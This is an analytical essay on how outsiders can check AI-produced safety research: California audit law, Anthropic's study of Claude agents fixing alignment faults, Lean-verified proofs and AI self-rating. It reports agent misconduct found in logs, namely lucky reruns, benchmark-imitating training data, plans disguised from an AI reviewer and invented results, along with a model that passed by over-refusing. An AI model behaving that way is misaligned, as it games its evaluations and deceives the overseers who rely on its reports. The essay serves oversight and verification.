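California's SB 813 leaves both of these largely open. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. A lab may pay its auditor at market rates as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

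The law requires that financial relationships not affect an auditor's judgment. Accenture's fee from Anthropic could probably meet that condition. Its joint business with Anthropic is a harder case because the law sets no limit on other work for the same client, and the agency could reasonably decide either way. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Readers can use a registry to identify auditors, but not to judge whether a particular audit was any good.

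Designated auditors will have to report every year on their methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require these reports to include what the auditors found at any lab.

SB 813's definition of an audit also narrowed before the bill was signed. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, included assessments against an advanced safety standard and audits of whether an AI model itself complied with state law. The signed version covers only the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has a process for setting its thresholds and followed it for Astra, without finding out whether Astra can speed up AI research.

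Such an audit could still help OpenAI in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 treats an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A jury might then hear that the company passed an audit, and someone would need to explain that the auditor never tested the model.

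## Whether safety results produced with AI can be checked

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found ways to correct ten common faults in other AI models and had outscored experienced safety researchers. Readers have to rely on the company's word that an AI did the research and that its fixes work.

The claim that an AI did the work is easier to check than the claim that the fixes work. The doctor can't prove that a chatbot only corrected her punctuation, but Anthropic released the software that ran its AI researchers, so other people can run it and see what Claude produces. The evidence that the fixes work depends on what the tests measure.

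### Ten faults, and a score for fixing them

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each fault to five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results. It then trained a small, publicly downloadable model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

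The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on, but not the test questions. For each fault, the researchers also held back one test that the agents never heard about.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | The test held back |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user disagrees | A new dataset with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | A different kind of disguise |
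| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool result | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
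| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about two people in other occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | European data-protection cases from the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how someone measures its goal | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

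The score works like the one for PostTrainBench Lite, except that it measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any of them. Scores of 50%, 50% and 5% have an ordinary average of 35% but a geometric mean of 23%, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

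Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains mostly held up on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and an AI judge grades the worst of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so even this final test relied on one of Anthropic's own models.

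### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and doing so took 6.4 hours on average.

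The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per fault. Scoring by geometric mean especially disadvantages people who get only one try, because an idea that improves all but one benchmark still scores zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities.

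The highest score among 150 attempts also tends to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would appear about 8 points better than it is.

Anthropic's announcement makes the difference between Claude and humans look larger than a like-for-like comparison would. Its chart for deception shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%. But Claude's figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six proposals. When Anthropic compares Claude's best method with the best human proposal, it says Claude's did 20% better.

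The study is still decent evidence that Claude can produce useful training methods cheaply. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid humans $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no clear difference.

### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Chen and colleagues' appendices contain some of the best evidence that a method can score well without fixing much. When they let the agents work on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). This is a good reason to use several benchmarks at once, as the main study did, but several benchmarks can all fail to detect the same problem.

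The deception result was much weaker in the Petri audit. The winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in Petri, where 1 is the safest grade and 10 the worst, it improved the model's average only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the audit is harsher and grades the worst moment of each conversation. But the fix for prompt injection improved the grade from 8.7 to 2.1 on the same kind of audit, or 86% of the way to 1.

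In the audit, a mid-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one on both of these faults. Much of the agents' later progress may therefore have raised the score without making the model noticeably safer, though Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure.

A model can also look safe by refusing to help. In a larger experiment, agents tried to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The top version scored 48, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. An outsider who saw only the ten safety scores would have picked it over the winner. Of the 73 versions the researchers rejected in that experiment, 69 refused too many harmless requests.

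The check on general abilities is rather weak. It rejects a method only if the model gets clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of 10 points can pass. Instruction-following fell in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the fixes had no effect and the runs were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. Some runs share a starting model, so they aren't fully independent, but the fixes probably did some damage.

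Anthropic's announcement says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities. The version of the paper on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other version's title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", is narrower and fits the evidence better.

### What an outsider can repeat

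Chen and colleagues say they have released their code and benchmarks, and the small models they trained were already public. An outsider could take a winning method, train the same model for half an hour on one rented processor, and run the tests. She could also repeat the whole search with five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, which would cost $960 per fault, plus the processors. The agents might well find a different method, but she could see whether it did about as well as the original.

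This is far more than outsiders can do with OpenAI's private debugging test. But the paper doesn't list transcripts of the agents' work among the released materials, so she would have to trust Anthropic about what happened during that work.

She couldn't repeat the experiment that matters most for Anthropic's own products because it used a private early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve that checkpoint and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was working directly to improve the checkpoint's Petri score, the same measure used in the comparison, so the 65% may overstate how much safer the checkpoint became.

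Anthropic adds that Sonnet's method was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its normal procedure. Readers can't check this because they don't know what that procedure involves. They can check the paper's smaller claim that Sonnet used about 2,400 training examples, while two published projects used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons, or about 125 and 580 times as many.

### When no benchmark can settle the question

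The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by human researchers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' version as if for the conference.

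The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example". The agent had given up on all its initial ideas within 14 hours, with 110 hours left.

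The other paper was about measuring and adjusting a model's personality traits. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well just by repeating those words. The traits also seemed hand-picked, and there was little data.

An AI reviewer had pointed out many of these problems, including the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They also had trouble with simple instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which a program could detect in a second. It took an expert, however, to see that an experiment couldn't answer the question.

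Kirgis and colleagues say that such a review takes days, which limited them to two papers, but they don't say how many hours the reviews took. The reviewers had also already spent months on the same questions. If a review takes two days, one expert would need nearly 13 working years to review 1,601 papers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar faults, but newer models may do better. They also published the reviews, so other experts can judge whether the rejections were fair.

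### Faults that only the logs reveal

Kirgis and colleagues learned much of this from the agents' logs. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A reader of the finished paper would see a cautious negative result, but not how little the agent had tried first. The logs also contained five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five, so none reached the final drafts.

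Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor search the logs of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases, some of more than one kind:

- In 26, the agent tested an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it.

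Selective reporting of this kind is hard to see in a paper, because an agent can test a method five times, report the best score, and still describe the method accurately. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its fault, and none became a result that the researchers reported. That is reassuring about this study, but the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and it may share blind spots with the agents. The monitor also relied on the agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

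People can report selectively too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Someone checking the logs of an accepted paper wouldn't see the other 19 submissions.

Honest mistakes may be harder to find than cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even if AI doesn't deliberately sabotage safety research, the research it produces could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, because much of the work involves tasks that are hard to supervise. A lab would then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Reading the logs wouldn't help much if everyone who reads them makes the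 same mistake.

Chen and colleagues answer that their own study is safer because benchmarks decide whether a fix works. On the blog, they describe the test as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". They were right to leave this phrase out of the other version, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

### What a computer can check in a proof

Mathematicians have a much better way to check work by an AI. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI, some with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing a proof in such detail that a small program can confirm that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether the author was honest.

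A smaller release two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, shows how this works. OpenAI says, in a description thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that its model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", which marks an unproved step. Anyone can download the files and run the check.

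A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but the statement may not match the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If someone mistypes the condition in Lean as "every natural number below 0", the statement becomes trivially true because there are no such numbers. Lean would then accept a proof that doesn't establish the paper's claim.

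A real mismatch could be much subtler, such as a definition that leaves out one awkward case. So a mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and check that nobody added an extra axiom. But she can skip the proof, which is usually far longer. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, she has to read everything. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of proofs for research-level problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

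Selective reporting also does less harm in mathematics than in safety research. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. A model that solves ten problems out of 1,000 is less impressive than one that solves ten out of ten, but the ten theorems are just as true. In a safety study, picking the best of many attempts makes the result less reliable, because the best score is partly due to luck.

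Most safety results can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody knows how to write "this model doesn't deceive people" as a formal statement. Deception has no agreed mathematical definition, and the claim covers conversations that haven't happened yet. A computer can confirm a model's score on a deception benchmark. But while an expert can judge whether a formal statement matches a paper's claim by reading a few definitions, they can't judge that way whether the score means the model will be honest in use. That depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody tested, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

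### Claude's rating of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's research and development AI has taken over. Anthropic's own models do the rating, so AI is assessing its own role in the work.

Rating errors can distort the index even if the models aren't biased in their own favor. Suppose Claude led 200 of 1,000 research tasks, and the rater wrongly credits it with leading 80 of the other 800. The index would be 28% instead of 20%. If the company then switches to a newer rater that wrongly credits Claude with 160 of those 800, the index would rise to 36%, although nothing about the work has changed.

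These numbers are invented, and the errors could go the other way. Kirgis and colleagues did find that AI reviewers were somewhat generous. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to drafts that the human experts rejected outright, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early versions. But this evidence covers only two papers, and reviewing a paper isn't the same as judging who led a task.

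Anthropic could test the index fairly cheaply by having people rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing the AI's ratings. They would need the original records, since Claude might overstate its own role in a summary. Ideally, some raters would come from outside the company. The index would be much more credible if the two sets of ratings agreed, and Anthropic could correct it if they didn't. Anthropic should also rate some old tasks again whenever it changes the AI rater.

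### Logs, new tests and repetition

Outsiders could check an AI-produced safety result in three main ways, which catch different faults.

| Check | What outsiders need | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the full logs | Transcripts of every attempt, including failures | Lucky reruns, dropped experiments, misreported results | A benchmark that measures the wrong thing |
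| Running new tests | The trained model, or the recipe and starting model | Methods that only suit the original benchmarks | Faults that nobody thinks to test |
| Repeating the study | Code, starting model and computing | Luck and technical mistakes | Mistakes that both teams make |

New tests are probably the most useful check, for the effort involved, on the small models in Anthropic's study. Training takes half an hour, and the biggest doubt is whether a fix works beyond the benchmarks Claude was optimizing for. Outsiders should write their tests after the lab has finalized its method, and keep them private until they have the results. The tests should also include harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

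Repetition is a better guard against luck. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered, they ran each version once. They warn that results vary more between runs of the same version than between versions, so they can't say which parts matter. Someone else could find out by running each version enough times. Chen and colleagues released their code, so outsiders could repeat the study. They could also repeat *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study in which agents also outperformed people, because Wen, Qiu and colleagues released their code for it.

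Of the three, only logs show what the researchers left out. Reading them all would take far too long, but a random sample can catch even uncommon problems. If 39 of 1,601 attempts involve cheating, a sample of 100 has a better than 90% chance of including at least one. An outsider who wants to check a particular result should start with the winning method and its closest rivals, where a lucky rerun would distort the result most. She could use an AI to help, preferably one from a different company than the agents she is checking.

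Someone at the lab should also be able to explain why the winning method works, much as Mirończuk would ask of an author. Claude wrote a short paper before each attempt, which makes this easier, and a second monitor rejected any paper that didn't match the code.

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on the Opus 4.8 experiment, because they don't have the checkpoint or the logs. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to get both. It could then run new audits on the version that Sonnet trained and the version that Anthropic released, and see whether the gap between them is still only 7 points on tests that Sonnet couldn't practise on.
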